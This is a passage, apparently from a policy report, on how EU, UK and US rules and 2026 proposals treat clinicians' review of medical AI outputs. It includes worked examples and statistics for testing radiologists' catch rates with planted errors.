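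The duty to suspend could discourage testing. If a hospital plants errors and finds that its radiologists miss most of them, it may have reason to think the tool presents a risk. If so, it must stop using the tool and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. It could avoid such a finding by not testing. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU AI Act*, which also cites a survey in which only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations.

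Shojaei and colleagues compared the AI Act with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the EU's law on the safety of medical devices, and found that duties on human oversight are mainly in the AI Act. They describe the guidance on those duties as limited. The amended AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and these could still specify what effective oversight means in practice.

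### Which health AI counts as high-risk

A system can be high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how the AI Act and device law fit together, and the law firm Hogan Lovells reproduces its table of device classes. Devices in the medium and higher risk classes (IIa, IIb and III) meet these conditions. Most class I devices don't, because manufacturers can assess them without an outside body. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls in class IIa or above, so the head-scan tool is high-risk.

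The other route depends on the system's purpose. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, health insurance pricing, and decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for healthcare services.

An AI scribe may fit neither description. According to *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, generating clinical text does not by itself make software high-risk, but being a medical device that needs outside assessment does. Whether a scribe is a medical device depends largely on the manufacturer's stated purpose. A scribe that only turns a conversation into a note may not be one, but a scribe that also suggests a diagnosis probably is. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the stated purpose includes sales and promotional material, so a manufacturer that advertises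 diagnostic help can't disclaim it in the manual.

The classification depends little on how dangerous an unnoticed error would be. The scribe that wrote "continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note could have harmed a patient, but if it was only a documentation tool, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply to it. The hospital would still have to support staff in learning about AI, a general duty under the Act that covers every AI system. The 2026 amendments softened that duty, and hospitals don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of knowledge.

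The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Osborne Clarke notes that the draft, which was open for comment until 23 July, creates no new obligations.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

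| Why the system is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Its use is on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 |
| It is, or is part of, a regulated product such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

Medical devices therefore have until August 2028. The Omnibus took machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. The device industry had lobbied for similar treatment, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that this effort failed and that medical technologies remain subject to the rules.

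The head-scan tool is a medical device, but it also sets the order in which a radiologist reads emergency patients' scans. If that counts as emergency triage, the tool would be high-risk on both grounds. The Omnibus specifies which assessment procedure such a system follows, but the article on dates does not specify which date applies. A cautious hospital would plan for December 2027.

Many tools already in use may remain outside the Act for longer. The Act will apply to a system first sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The date of sale is when the manufacturer sold the first unit of that model, so a hospital could buy an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include tools in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

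The rules for devices may also change before they apply. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where manufacturers can rely on equally protective device law instead of parts of the AI Act. This could limit Article 14, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26. According to Osborne Clarke, a separate Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 would go further and move medical devices to the group of products that the AI Act covers only to a limited extent. Articles 14 and 26 would then no longer apply to them directly.

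### When data protection law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, and generally require the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

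European data protection regulators said in joint guidelines in 2018 that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A hospital therefore can't claim that its decisions aren't "solely" automated just because someone signs every output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data and have an actual influence on the result.

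The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because they would have to ask the bank to explain a score it had not calculated and could not explain.

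This reasoning doesn't directly apply to a radiologist, who can look at the scan and judge the finding herself. But the case makes it risky for a hospital to rely on the fact that a person took the last step. If radiologists sign whatever the tool proposes, a patient could argue that the tool made the decision, although close agreement may only mean that the tool is accurate.

When the prostate scan system studied by Shojaei and colleagues classifies a scan with high confidence as showing no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. A radiologist reads only the remaining scans. The AI Act could allow this if staff supervise the system as a whole, because the oversight it requires depends on the system's risk and autonomy. Under the GDPR, however, nobody has taken part in the decision about a man whose scan the system clears. If that decision affects him significantly, as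 a missed cancer would, the hospital needs one of the GDPR's exceptions.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that proposed changes to the GDPR, part of a wider package, were still being negotiated.

### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, replaces Article 22 with new rules. These state explicitly that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

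The Act relaxes the general limits on automated decisions but keeps strict ones for decisions that use health data. An organisation may fully automate a significant decision of this kind only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law calls for it and there is a substantial public interest. It must then tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

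The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has long-standing guidance on AI and data protection that predates the Act. It names these signs of real involvement:

- Reviewers check the system's recommendation and do not apply it routinely.
- They take an active part and have a real influence on the decision.
- They have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.
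- They weigh and interpret the recommendation, and consider all the available input data.
- They also take account of other relevant factors.

Some of these signs concern the reviewer's position, which a hospital can document with job descriptions, but others concern her conduct, which it can document only with records of actual cases. For a head scan, "all the available input data" would include every slice, and "other factors" might include an earlier scan or the patient's fall that morning.

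The guidance also recommends analysing how often reviewers accept or reject the output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. EU and UK data protection law also requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply. A hospital that relies on its radiologists to keep a decision outside the rules on automation should therefore be able to show that they really review it. It does not have to measure a catch rate, but few other records would provide such direct evidence of review.

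### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation can determine whether the FDA regulates the software. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with the kind of medical information clinicians normally use, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

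In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how software can meet the last condition. The developer should state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. The developer should also describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it draws on and how well it performed in testing. The clinician should see what patient information a recommendation is based on and whether any important data are missing.

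A program that recommends a lower dose of a blood thinner might meet the condition by showing the patient's kidney function, the guideline it applied and a warning that the latest recorded weight is two years old. An instruction to halve the dose, with no explanation, would not be enough. The guidance treats software for time-critical decisions as a device because even a full explanation would not help a clinician who had to act within seconds.

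The condition concerns what the software enables, so the developer doesn't have to show that clinicians read the explanation. If the software qualifies, the FDA does not review it as a device, and nobody has to test before sale whether clinicians can spot its mistakes. The exemption therefore relies on clinicians' review but doesn't require anyone to check that it takes place. A reasonable argument for the exemption is that doctors have always used textbooks and dosing tables that no regulator tested with doctors. But the software, unlike those sources, produces a recommendation for a particular patient, and this makes it easier for doctors to skip the checking.

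The head-scan tool can't use the exemption, because it analyses images.

### What human-factors validation tests

The FDA has a method, called human-factors validation, for testing before sale whether a device's intended users can operate it safely in realistic conditions. The agency's 2016 guidance focuses on critical tasks, those where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm, including by compromising a patient's care.

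The manufacturer first works out which tasks are critical. It then recruits people who represent the tool's users, with at least 15 from each distinct group. Radiologists and emergency doctors would be separate groups if both used the tool. Participants get the same training as real users and work with the final design in a setting like the one where it will be used. Observers record mistakes and near misses, then ask the participants what went wrong. The FDA sets no general pass mark, but the manufacturer has to explain the cause of each serious mistake and show that it has reduced the risk as far as practicable.

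The manufacturer's choice of critical tasks largely determines whether the validation tests clinicians' review of the tool's output or only their use of its controls. For the head-scan tool, a simulated night shift might include a full worklist, phone calls and a scan on which the tool has outlined a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed. If the manufacturer lists recognising a false outline as a critical task, the validation becomes a planted-error test much like those described earlier. If it lists only opening the scan, reading the alert and signing the report, participants can pass without seeing a wrong output.

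Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems but too few to measure how often radiologists catch a false outline. If one radiologist in ten would accept the outline, there is a 21 per cent chance that none of the 15 will (0.9 to the power of 15). Even if all 15 reject it, as many as 18 per cent of all radiologists could still accept it. Because the test is a rehearsal, it also can't show how radiologists review after months of routine use.

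### One head-scan tool under all three regimes

Suppose a manufacturer sells the head-scan tool in the EU, Britain and the United States, and the radiologists at one hospital accept every output for the first six months of use, including several false outlines. Suppose also that the EU's high-risk duties already apply and that none of the errors has yet caused serious harm.

| | Proof likely to satisfy the rules | Who supplies it | When |
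|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design documents, instructions, working override and stop functions | Manufacturer | Before sale |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Trained reviewers with authority, monitoring reports, logs | Hospital | During use |
| EU and UK data protection law | Evidence that radiologists assess the scans and influence the decisions | Hospital | During use |
| FDA device rules | Performance data and, where there are critical tasks, human-factors validation | Manufacturer | Before sale |

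The manufacturer could still show that it complied with the AI Act, because the override button works even though nobody pressed it. The hospital could produce training certificates, a roster and complete logs. It might well have met its duties, unless the manufacturer's instructions required it to check accepted outputs. An inspector who read the logs could still ask why the override rate was zero.

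The hospital would have more trouble with data protection law, in both the UK and the EU. The job descriptions would show that the radiologists had authority to disagree, but if a patient complained, the hospital would also need evidence that they had assessed the scans. Six months without a single change, despite several false outlines, would count against the hospital. The worklist would be a further problem because the radiologist takes no part in reordering it. If a delay could seriously affect a patient, the radiologist's later reading of the scan does not count as involvement in the decision to delay.

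In the United States, the tool would be cleared based on tests that the manufacturer completed before the hospital bought it. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they need not report an unread scan that harmed nobody. Some state laws on insurance denials specify what a reviewer must consider in each case. The FDA's rules contain no comparable instruction for the radiologist, and they do not require the hospital to repeat the manufacturer's simulated night shift with its own staff.

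## Proposals to test review as a safeguard, and their critics

In 2026, several groups proposed ways for hospitals and companies to test human review more thoroughly than the law requires. Critics doubt that clinicians can reliably oversee AI under present conditions and want hospitals and developers to take more of the responsibility.

### The four conditions from purchase to retirement

One proposal comes from a collaboration between Duke Health in the United States and Erasmus MC in the Netherlands. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen want hospitals to secure the four conditions for meaningful involvement throughout a system's life, from procurement and deployment to monitoring and decommissioning. They argue that hospitals must design oversight into the clinical, organisational and technical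 environment rather than rely on each clinician's vigilance.

For the head-scan tool, a hospital could put this idea into practice with checks such as these:

| | Before purchase | At go-live | In routine use | At retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Manufacturer's list of known failures; results on the hospital's own past scans | Radiologists' scores on a test of those failures | Scores of new staff, and of everyone after an update | Radiologists' accuracy without the tool |
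| **Time** | Minutes per check × expected outputs per shift | Timed checks on real shifts | Minutes available per output on the busiest shifts | Time to clear a night's list without the tool |
| **Authority** | Names of those who can restrict or withdraw the tool | Written right to issue a different report | What happened to overrides, and to the people who made them | Named person who decides on withdrawal and hears radiologists' concerns |
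| **Means to intervene** | Demonstration of the override and the off switch | Drill in which staff use both | Share of overrides that reached the final report | Trial run of the worklist without the tool |

Before buying an AI tool, a hospital can estimate whether its radiologists will have enough time to check the tool's outputs. If a careful check takes four minutes and the hospital expects 60 outputs on an eight-hour night shift, checking will take half the shift. If the hospital can't spare those hours, its radiologists will have to skip some checks or rush them.

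The hospital can also use test scores and drills to measure the radiologists' knowledge and their means to intervene. Their authority is harder to measure, but the hospital can follow up a sample of overrides to see how many stood and whether anyone faced pressure to withdraw them. If there were no overrides, planted errors would at least give the radiologists a reason to disagree.

### VITAL: rating risk before counting on the reviewer

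Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a way to validate AI agents used in drug development. People set such an agent's goal, but it plans its own steps, retrieves information and operates other software. It might rank hospitals as clinical trial sites or suggest what to do about a trial that is recruiting too few patients. The framework treats human review as a control that needs its own validation. It isn't meant for bedside care, but a hospital could take the same approach.

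The researchers reviewed 113 publications and other documents and compared seven groups of regulations and standards, rating how fully each group covered the issues that agents raise. They also interviewed 18 experts from drug development, research services and AI computing, then refined the framework in workshops. They found existing guidance fairly strong on intended use, data quality and monitoring, but weaker on how to limit an agent's autonomy or reconstruct its steps. AstraZeneca supported the work, and two of the four example applications are its own systems. The roles listed for the interviewees don't include patients.

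VITAL has four layers: defining the use and its risk, setting up basic controls, testing the system's behaviour, and documenting the evidence. The risk score determines how much testing a system needs:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

The factor A runs from 1, for a system that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The other factors are multipliers that start at 1 and rise if errors are hard to undo, the system is hard to understand or patients could suffer. Assessors are supposed to calculate the score before accounting for controls such as human review. One of AstraZeneca's systems analyses how prevalent diseases are and how doctors treat them. People approve its work at four points, but it still scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, which is "high".

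VITAL's scale shows how this approach would rate the head-scan tool, though VITAL wasn't designed for it. When advising on diagnosis, the tool would have an A of 5 and a patient-impact multiplier of 3, for a score of at least 15. That score is also "high", but a special rule for direct patient care raises the rating to "very high". When the tool reorders the worklist, it acts without anyone's approval, which raises A to 7 and, under another rule, makes the risk "critical". A promise that a radiologist will check the scans later would not lower either rating.

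Risk and review aren't fully separate, though. Under VITAL, a system gets a lower A if its advice is "non-binding" because a person decides, and an error is rated as easy to reverse if people can reject the output. Partly for these reasons, the site-selection system scores 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9, or "moderate". If staff approved every ranking unread, more realistic values would be 7 for A and 1.25 for reversibility, which give 10.9, or "high". Burugupalli and colleagues say that A should reflect what an agent could do if its controls failed. An assessor who follows that rule should count nominal involvement as one such failure.

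The numbers are also illustrative, as the researchers acknowledge. When they tried a narrower set of multipliers, three of the four applications dropped to a lower risk category.

### Whether the reviewer comes in at the right time

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result, so the timing of review matters. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may reject an absurd one but fail to notice that the agent lost information earlier. If she approves the plan at the start, she has little control over what the agent does next. Burugupalli and colleagues count review as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. Validation should therefore establish whether she can still see and challenge a failure when she is supposed to step in.

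When selecting trial sites, the agent might lose the data on whether each hospital has room for another trial and still produce a plausible ranking. A validator could rerun a past selection without those data, show the result to the usual reviewer on the usual screen, and record whether she notices the gap. If she misses it but finds it on a screen that lists every source and its date, the company needs to change the display. If she finds it only after staff have contacted the hospitals, the review comes too late.

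A hospital could run the same test on an agent that gathers a patient's results, drafts a discharge plan and books the follow-up. The hospital would leave out one recent blood test and see whether the physician who signs the plan notices.

Burugupalli and colleagues recommend human-review testing for higher-risk agents but let each organisation set the pass mark. They acknowledge that their examples do not establish how well VITAL works. They plan to evaluate it over 12 to 18 months on three to five systems, mainly measuring whether different assessors assign the same risk category, how long validation takes and how many known failures it detects. None of these measures would show how often reviewers catch errors in routine use.

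### Oversight beyond the bedside

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body for people who work with health data and software, has drafted policy positions on AI that supports clinical decisions. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* divide "human in the loop" into four loops:

- **Design:** clinicians and patients help to create and refine the tool.
- **Clinical:** someone receives the output and accepts, changes or overrides it.
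- **Governance:** the organisation decides which tools to use, where, and on what evidence.
- **Learning:** people monitor the tool, check its accuracy and fairness, manage updates and take responsibility when the model changes.

AMIA says "clinician checks output" is not enough, because clinicians have limited information and their training is medical, not computational. At a minimum, it wants developers to describe the training data and supply something like a drug label, with indications and contraindications. It also wants people, not just a second AI, to review the system's explanations and documentation. AMIA calls for federal rules to replace differing state laws, and for a Medicare pilot programme to study how people and AI work together.

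These proposals include little on testing clinicians' review. AMIA's topics for the pilot include privacy, the burden on clinicians and checking for invented content, but not how often clinicians catch errors. AMIA also writes that a tool's risk depends on the degree of human supervision, and that tools whose output goes through a clinician are generally seen as lower risk. This gives developers credit for clinician review that nobody has tested. VITAL takes a safer approach because it rates the risk first and then asks for evidence that the review works.

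Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who does what. An organisation describes the task and the AI system, then lists the people, technology and procedures for each layer of oversight. It also records how people in each layer monitor the system, assess risks, make decisions and intervene. The table gives the main entries for the head-scan tool. Its last row, an addition to the template, lists questions for a stage review.

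| | Bedside | System level | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Radiologist | Senior radiologists, safety officers, developers | Compliance officer |
| **What they watch** | Each output, next to the scan | Trends in errors over days or weeks | Patient reports, legal and contractual duties |
| **What they can do** | Change the report | Limit the tool to certain patients, suspend it, retrain it | Require the developer to retrain it |
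| **What to ask** | What share of wrong outputs did she correct? | How long did it take to act on a bad trend? | Did the developer do what the hospital required? |

A clinician's correction may help only one patient if the hospital's safety staff never hear about it. If five radiologists each delete a false outline caused by the same scanner and none of them reports it, the safety officer may never learn of the pattern. A hospital can test for this problem by planting the same error in several radiologists' test cases and checking whether anyone connects the reports.

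Gaube and colleagues tried the template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. The template can expose such gaps on paper, but it can't show whether the people named in it do their jobs. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to turn legal requirements for oversight into testable criteria.

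### Time and information

Critics argue that better documents and clearer roles won't solve the basic problem. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object that the usual model assumes clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call human review more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection. Price (2025) writes in a law journal article, *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, that research increasingly shows clinicians are poorly prepared for this task.

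All three say that clinicians lack the time. A stage review can test this claim by timing clinicians' reviews. A hospital can remedy the shortage by hiring staff, reducing the number of outputs or asking clinicians to check fewer things. Where there are too few clinicians to begin with, a stage review can only document the problem. Abulibdeh and colleagues consider oversight that depends on constant human availability unrealistic in many poorer countries, and possibly harmful. Penda's clinics partly avoided this problem by having the AI check the clinician's work.

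The critics also say that clinicians lack the information to recognise a flawed system. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises Price's example of software for detecting pneumonia on X-rays, which worked well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere. The software had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Price also notes that fewer than 5 per cent of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data.

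Planted errors can show whether clinicians recognise a wrong output, and training can teach them the tool's known weaknesses. But clinicians cannot be taught undisclosed facts about the data used to develop the tool. The hospital can demand those facts from the developer before purchase, and otherwise it can only record that they are missing. Clinicians may be able to catch the software's errors without knowing why it makes them. For example, a radiologist who sees clear lungs can reject a false finding of pneumonia without knowing that the software had learned the wrong features.

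### Harms that no single case reveals

Even a careful clinician cannot see some harms at the bedside. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. They add that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms that arise from a combination of characteristics, such as a patient's sex and ethnicity.

Suppose the head-scan tool misses 10 per cent of bleeds in one group of patients and 20 per cent in another. If a radiologist sees ten bleeds a year in the second group, the tool would miss two of them on average, compared with one if it worked as well as it does in the first group. She couldn't tell that difference from chance. An auditor would need about 200 confirmed bleeds from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Dividing patients by three characteristics with two values each would create eight groups, so the auditor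 would need about 1,600 bleeds, even if the groups were all the same size.

A stage review can test for such harms if it pools enough cases, includes bleeds that the tool and the radiologist both missed, and records the relevant characteristics. Small hospitals would have to combine their data. If the auditor finds a disparity, the hospital can restrict the tool or press the developer to fix it. The critics are right that bedside review can't detect these harms, but this is a reason to add system-level oversight while continuing to review individual cases.

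### Blame

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy. If she overrides it and the tool turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that having a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

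*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* finds a similar problem in the EU AI Act. The clinician is accountable for her oversight, but she depends on a system that a manufacturer designed and a hospital deployed. She cannot verify the instructions that come with it, and often the hospital cannot either.

A stage review can test part of this argument. The hospital can measure how much longer it takes to override an output than to accept it, and ask clinicians whether fear of the consequences has led them to accept outputs they doubted. It can then shorten the override forms and promise in writing to support reasonable overrides. But it can't change liability law, so it can only document any blame that comes from the courts.

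The review could also be used against clinicians. If the hospital records how many planted errors each radiologist catches, a patient's lawyer may ask for those figures after a missed bleed. Reporting results by department would reduce this risk, but would also make it harder to help radiologists who do badly. But if a hospital has found that its radiologists miss most planted errors, it can hardly blame the next miss on one person's lapse, so documenting the problem moves some of the responsibility to the institution.

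### The case for making institutions and developers responsible

The strongest reason for moving responsibility away from clinicians is that institutions and developers control most of what makes review work. The hospital chooses the tool, sets the caseload and can see results across patients. The developer knows the training data and can change the model. A radiologist controls none of these things, so holding her liable gives the hospital and the developer little reason to improve them. Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore want to make the organisations that design and deploy these tools liable. They would also give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems.

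Price would go further and eventually stop relying on constant oversight by clinicians. According to The Regulatory Review, he wants the FDA and medical organisations to evaluate AI systems with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to check random samples once the systems are in use. His argument is partly about access to care, and he told Michigan Law that a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer.

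Testing AI this way would also show whether patients depend on the reviewer. If the system alone is safe enough, the hospital can stop relying on her to catch its errors. Clinicians' poor record at catching errors doesn't by itself justify removing them from review, because a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors may still protect many patients, provided she doesn't override too many correct outputs. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, but adds that such studies don't capture the full range of clinical practice.

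Price recognises that moving responsibility to hospitals also has a problem. Testing AI locally takes expertise and staff that many small or poorly funded hospitals don't have, so they may pass the work back to their clinicians. National bodies or groups of hospitals would have to do some of the testing for these hospitals.

### Someone still has to judge the individual patient

A system that works well on average can still be wrong for a particular patient. The radiologist may know that a bright spot on a head scan was already there five years ago, or that the patient had surgery last week. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* therefore divides the work among three groups. Developers define the intended use, document the system's limits and validate updates. Healthcare organisations handle procurement, local testing, training and monitoring. Clinicians interpret the output for each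 patient. Patients also seem to want clinicians involved. In an international survey that the review cites, 92.3 per cent of patients thought an endoscopist's oversight was necessary.

The critics can accept much of this reply. Price expects people to stay involved in many AI-assisted decisions for a long time, and asks hospitals to specify what those people should do. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking its accuracy, and a clinician may be good at one but have no time for the other.

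In practice, the two jobs are hard to separate, because deciding whether an output applies to a patient also means looking for errors. But checking whether an output is wrong for one patient is a narrower task than judging the whole system, and a hospital can test it by planting cases in which the AI's output looks reasonable from the scan alone but conflicts with the patient's history, such as an old calcium deposit flagged as a new bleed. A radiologist who misses these cases isn't adding the knowledge of the patient that justifies her role.

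Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, suggest a middle way in which human experts review an algorithm's decision only if someone appeals. This would give experts more time for each case they review. It suits decisions that people know about and can contest, such as a refusal to pay for treatment, though few patients in the insurance cases appealed. It works less well for head scans, because a patient whose bleed the tool missed doesn't know there is anything to appeal. Yu wants patients to have a right to contest AI recommendations and reach a human reviewer, but acknowledges that unconscious patients may be unable to use this right.

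## Combining the tests in one hospital review

A hospital cannot run every test described so far on every AI tool it uses, so it needs to know what each test would add and what resources it would take. It needs to know this early, because some tests depend on a baseline measured before the tool goes live.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Main cost | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
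| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the material | Whether a slow review was any good | Almost none once the software logs each case | From the first day |
| Override or edit rate | Sudden changes in how reviewers work | Whether the overrides were right | Almost none | From the first day |
| Expert check of live cases | Errors that reviewers caught, missed or introduced | Rare errors, unless the sample is very large | Many hours of expert reading | After a few hundred outputs |
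| Planted errors | The catch rate on known errors | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant | Building the cases, and reviewers' time | In simulation before go-live, then in routine work |
| First judgement | Whether the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one | How reviewers behave when nothing makes them think first | Up to a minute or two per sampled case | Any time |
| AI alone, clinician alone and both together | What each contributes | Effects of real workload, if done in a test session | Two readings of each case | Before go-live and after major changes |
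| Sessions with the AI off | Whether unaided performance has held up | Whether clinicians use their skill when the AI is on | Patients in those sessions lose the AI's help | Baseline before go-live, then some months later |
| Following overrides to the final decision | Whether objections take effect | Errors that nobody objected to | A few minutes per override | As soon as there are overrides |

The hospital should run the easiest tests first, because a clear failure on one of them can make the others unnecessary. If the logged times are far too short for anyone to be reviewing the scans, the hospital doesn't need to plant errors to confirm it.

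### Two teams with the same override rate

This example uses an invented hospital and invented figures. The hospital has used the head-scan tool for three months at two sites, with twelve radiologists in team A at one site and twelve in team B at the other. At each site the tool has produced 1,000 outputs, each stating whether the scan shows a bleed, and 50 of them were wrong. The software log records 64 overrides by each team, a rate of 6.4 per cent.

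| | Team A | Team B | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected | 19 of 950 | 54 of 950 | 0 of 950 |
| Total overrides | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Errors left | 5 + 19 = 24 | 40 + 54 = 94 | 50 |

Team A removes about half of the errors, while team B nearly doubles them. Both would meet a minimum override rate of 5 per cent. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases and checking the reasons for rejections, the time spent and the reviewers' training alongside the correction rate.

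At this stage the hospital knows only the two totals of 64. Its cheapest next step is to have independent radiologists judge the overridden scans, 128 in all, because:

errors left = AI errors − errors caught + correct outputs wrongly rejected

The last two terms come from the overridden scans, which show that team A removed 26 more errors than it introduced and team B introduced 44 more than it removed. The hospital can learn this without knowing how many errors the tool made.

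The hospital still doesn't know how many errors the teams missed. Team A's 45 catches would be excellent if the tool made 50 errors and poor if it made 150. Each team's missed errors are among the 936 outputs it accepted. A random sample of 200 accepted outputs from each team would contain about one missed error for team A and nine for team B, so the hospital would learn little about team A's catch rate.

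The totals also give all errors equal weight, regardless of harm. If the 45 errors team A caught were all false alarms and its 19 wrongful overrides all dismissed real bleeds, the team would have halved the number of errors but left patients worse off. The hospital should therefore count missed bleeds separately.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose the hospital plants 30 errors and a team catches 24, or 80 per cent. The true catch rate could be higher or lower, because another 30 errors would have given a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual margin of error, gives a plausible range:

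[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed catch rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from 63 to 90 per cent if clinicians catch 24 of 30 planted errors, and from 72 to 86 per cent if they catch 96 of 120. Planting four times as many errors makes the interval about half as wide.

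Whether 30 is enough depends on how close the team is to the pass mark. If the hospital requires a catch rate above 65 per cent, catching 24 out of 30 doesn't show whether a team meets it. A team that catches six out of 30 has an interval from 10 to 37 per cent, and planting another 90 errors would not change the result. The hospital can therefore start with 30 errors per team and continue to 120 only if the result is unclear. It should write this rule down beforehand, because if it keeps adding cases until a team passes, it will eventually pass a bad team.

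These intervals assume that each planted error is an independent test, but several errors go to the same radiologist. Suppose six radiologists review 20 planted errors each. Four of them catch 19, one catches all 20 and the sixth catches none. The total is again 96 out of 120, or 80 per cent, but no radiologist's own rate is close to that, and patients whose scans go to the sixth have no protection.

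Statisticians adjust for this clustering by reducing the sample size:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of planted errors per radiologist. The correlation ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 if they are no more alike than different people's to 1 if they are identical. With 12 radiologists, ten errors each and a ρ of 0.1, the 120 errors give about as much information as 63 independent ones, and the interval for 96 catches widens to between 69 and 88 per cent. With six radiologists and 20 errors each, the 120 errors would give about as much information as 41 independent ones. A hospital therefore learns more by testing additional radiologists than by giving the same few more errors. Showing everybody the same scan creates a similar problem, because one unusually easy case then counts 12 times.

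Ten errors per person are too few to grade individuals. A radiologist who catches all of her first five could still have a true catch rate as low as 57 per cent. The hospital can use individual results to spot someone who misses nearly everything, but should otherwise report results by team. It should also report each kind of error separately, because deleting a false outline is easier than finding a bleed that the tool did not mark.

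### Making the test resemble ordinary work

People tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested. Forensic laboratories have dealt with this problem for decades. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on samples disguised as routine work than on declared tests. *Blind testing in firearms* adds that declared tests are often too easy and differ from real cases in packaging and paperwork.

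The Houston Forensic Science Center, where Hundl and colleagues worked, sends its analysts made-up cases presented as real ones from the police. Before making the samples, staff studied how real evidence arrived, including how requests were worded. From 2015 to 2018 they submitted 973 test samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. The staff who made the samples belonged to a separate quality division that reported directly to senior management, so no analyst prepared her own department's test.

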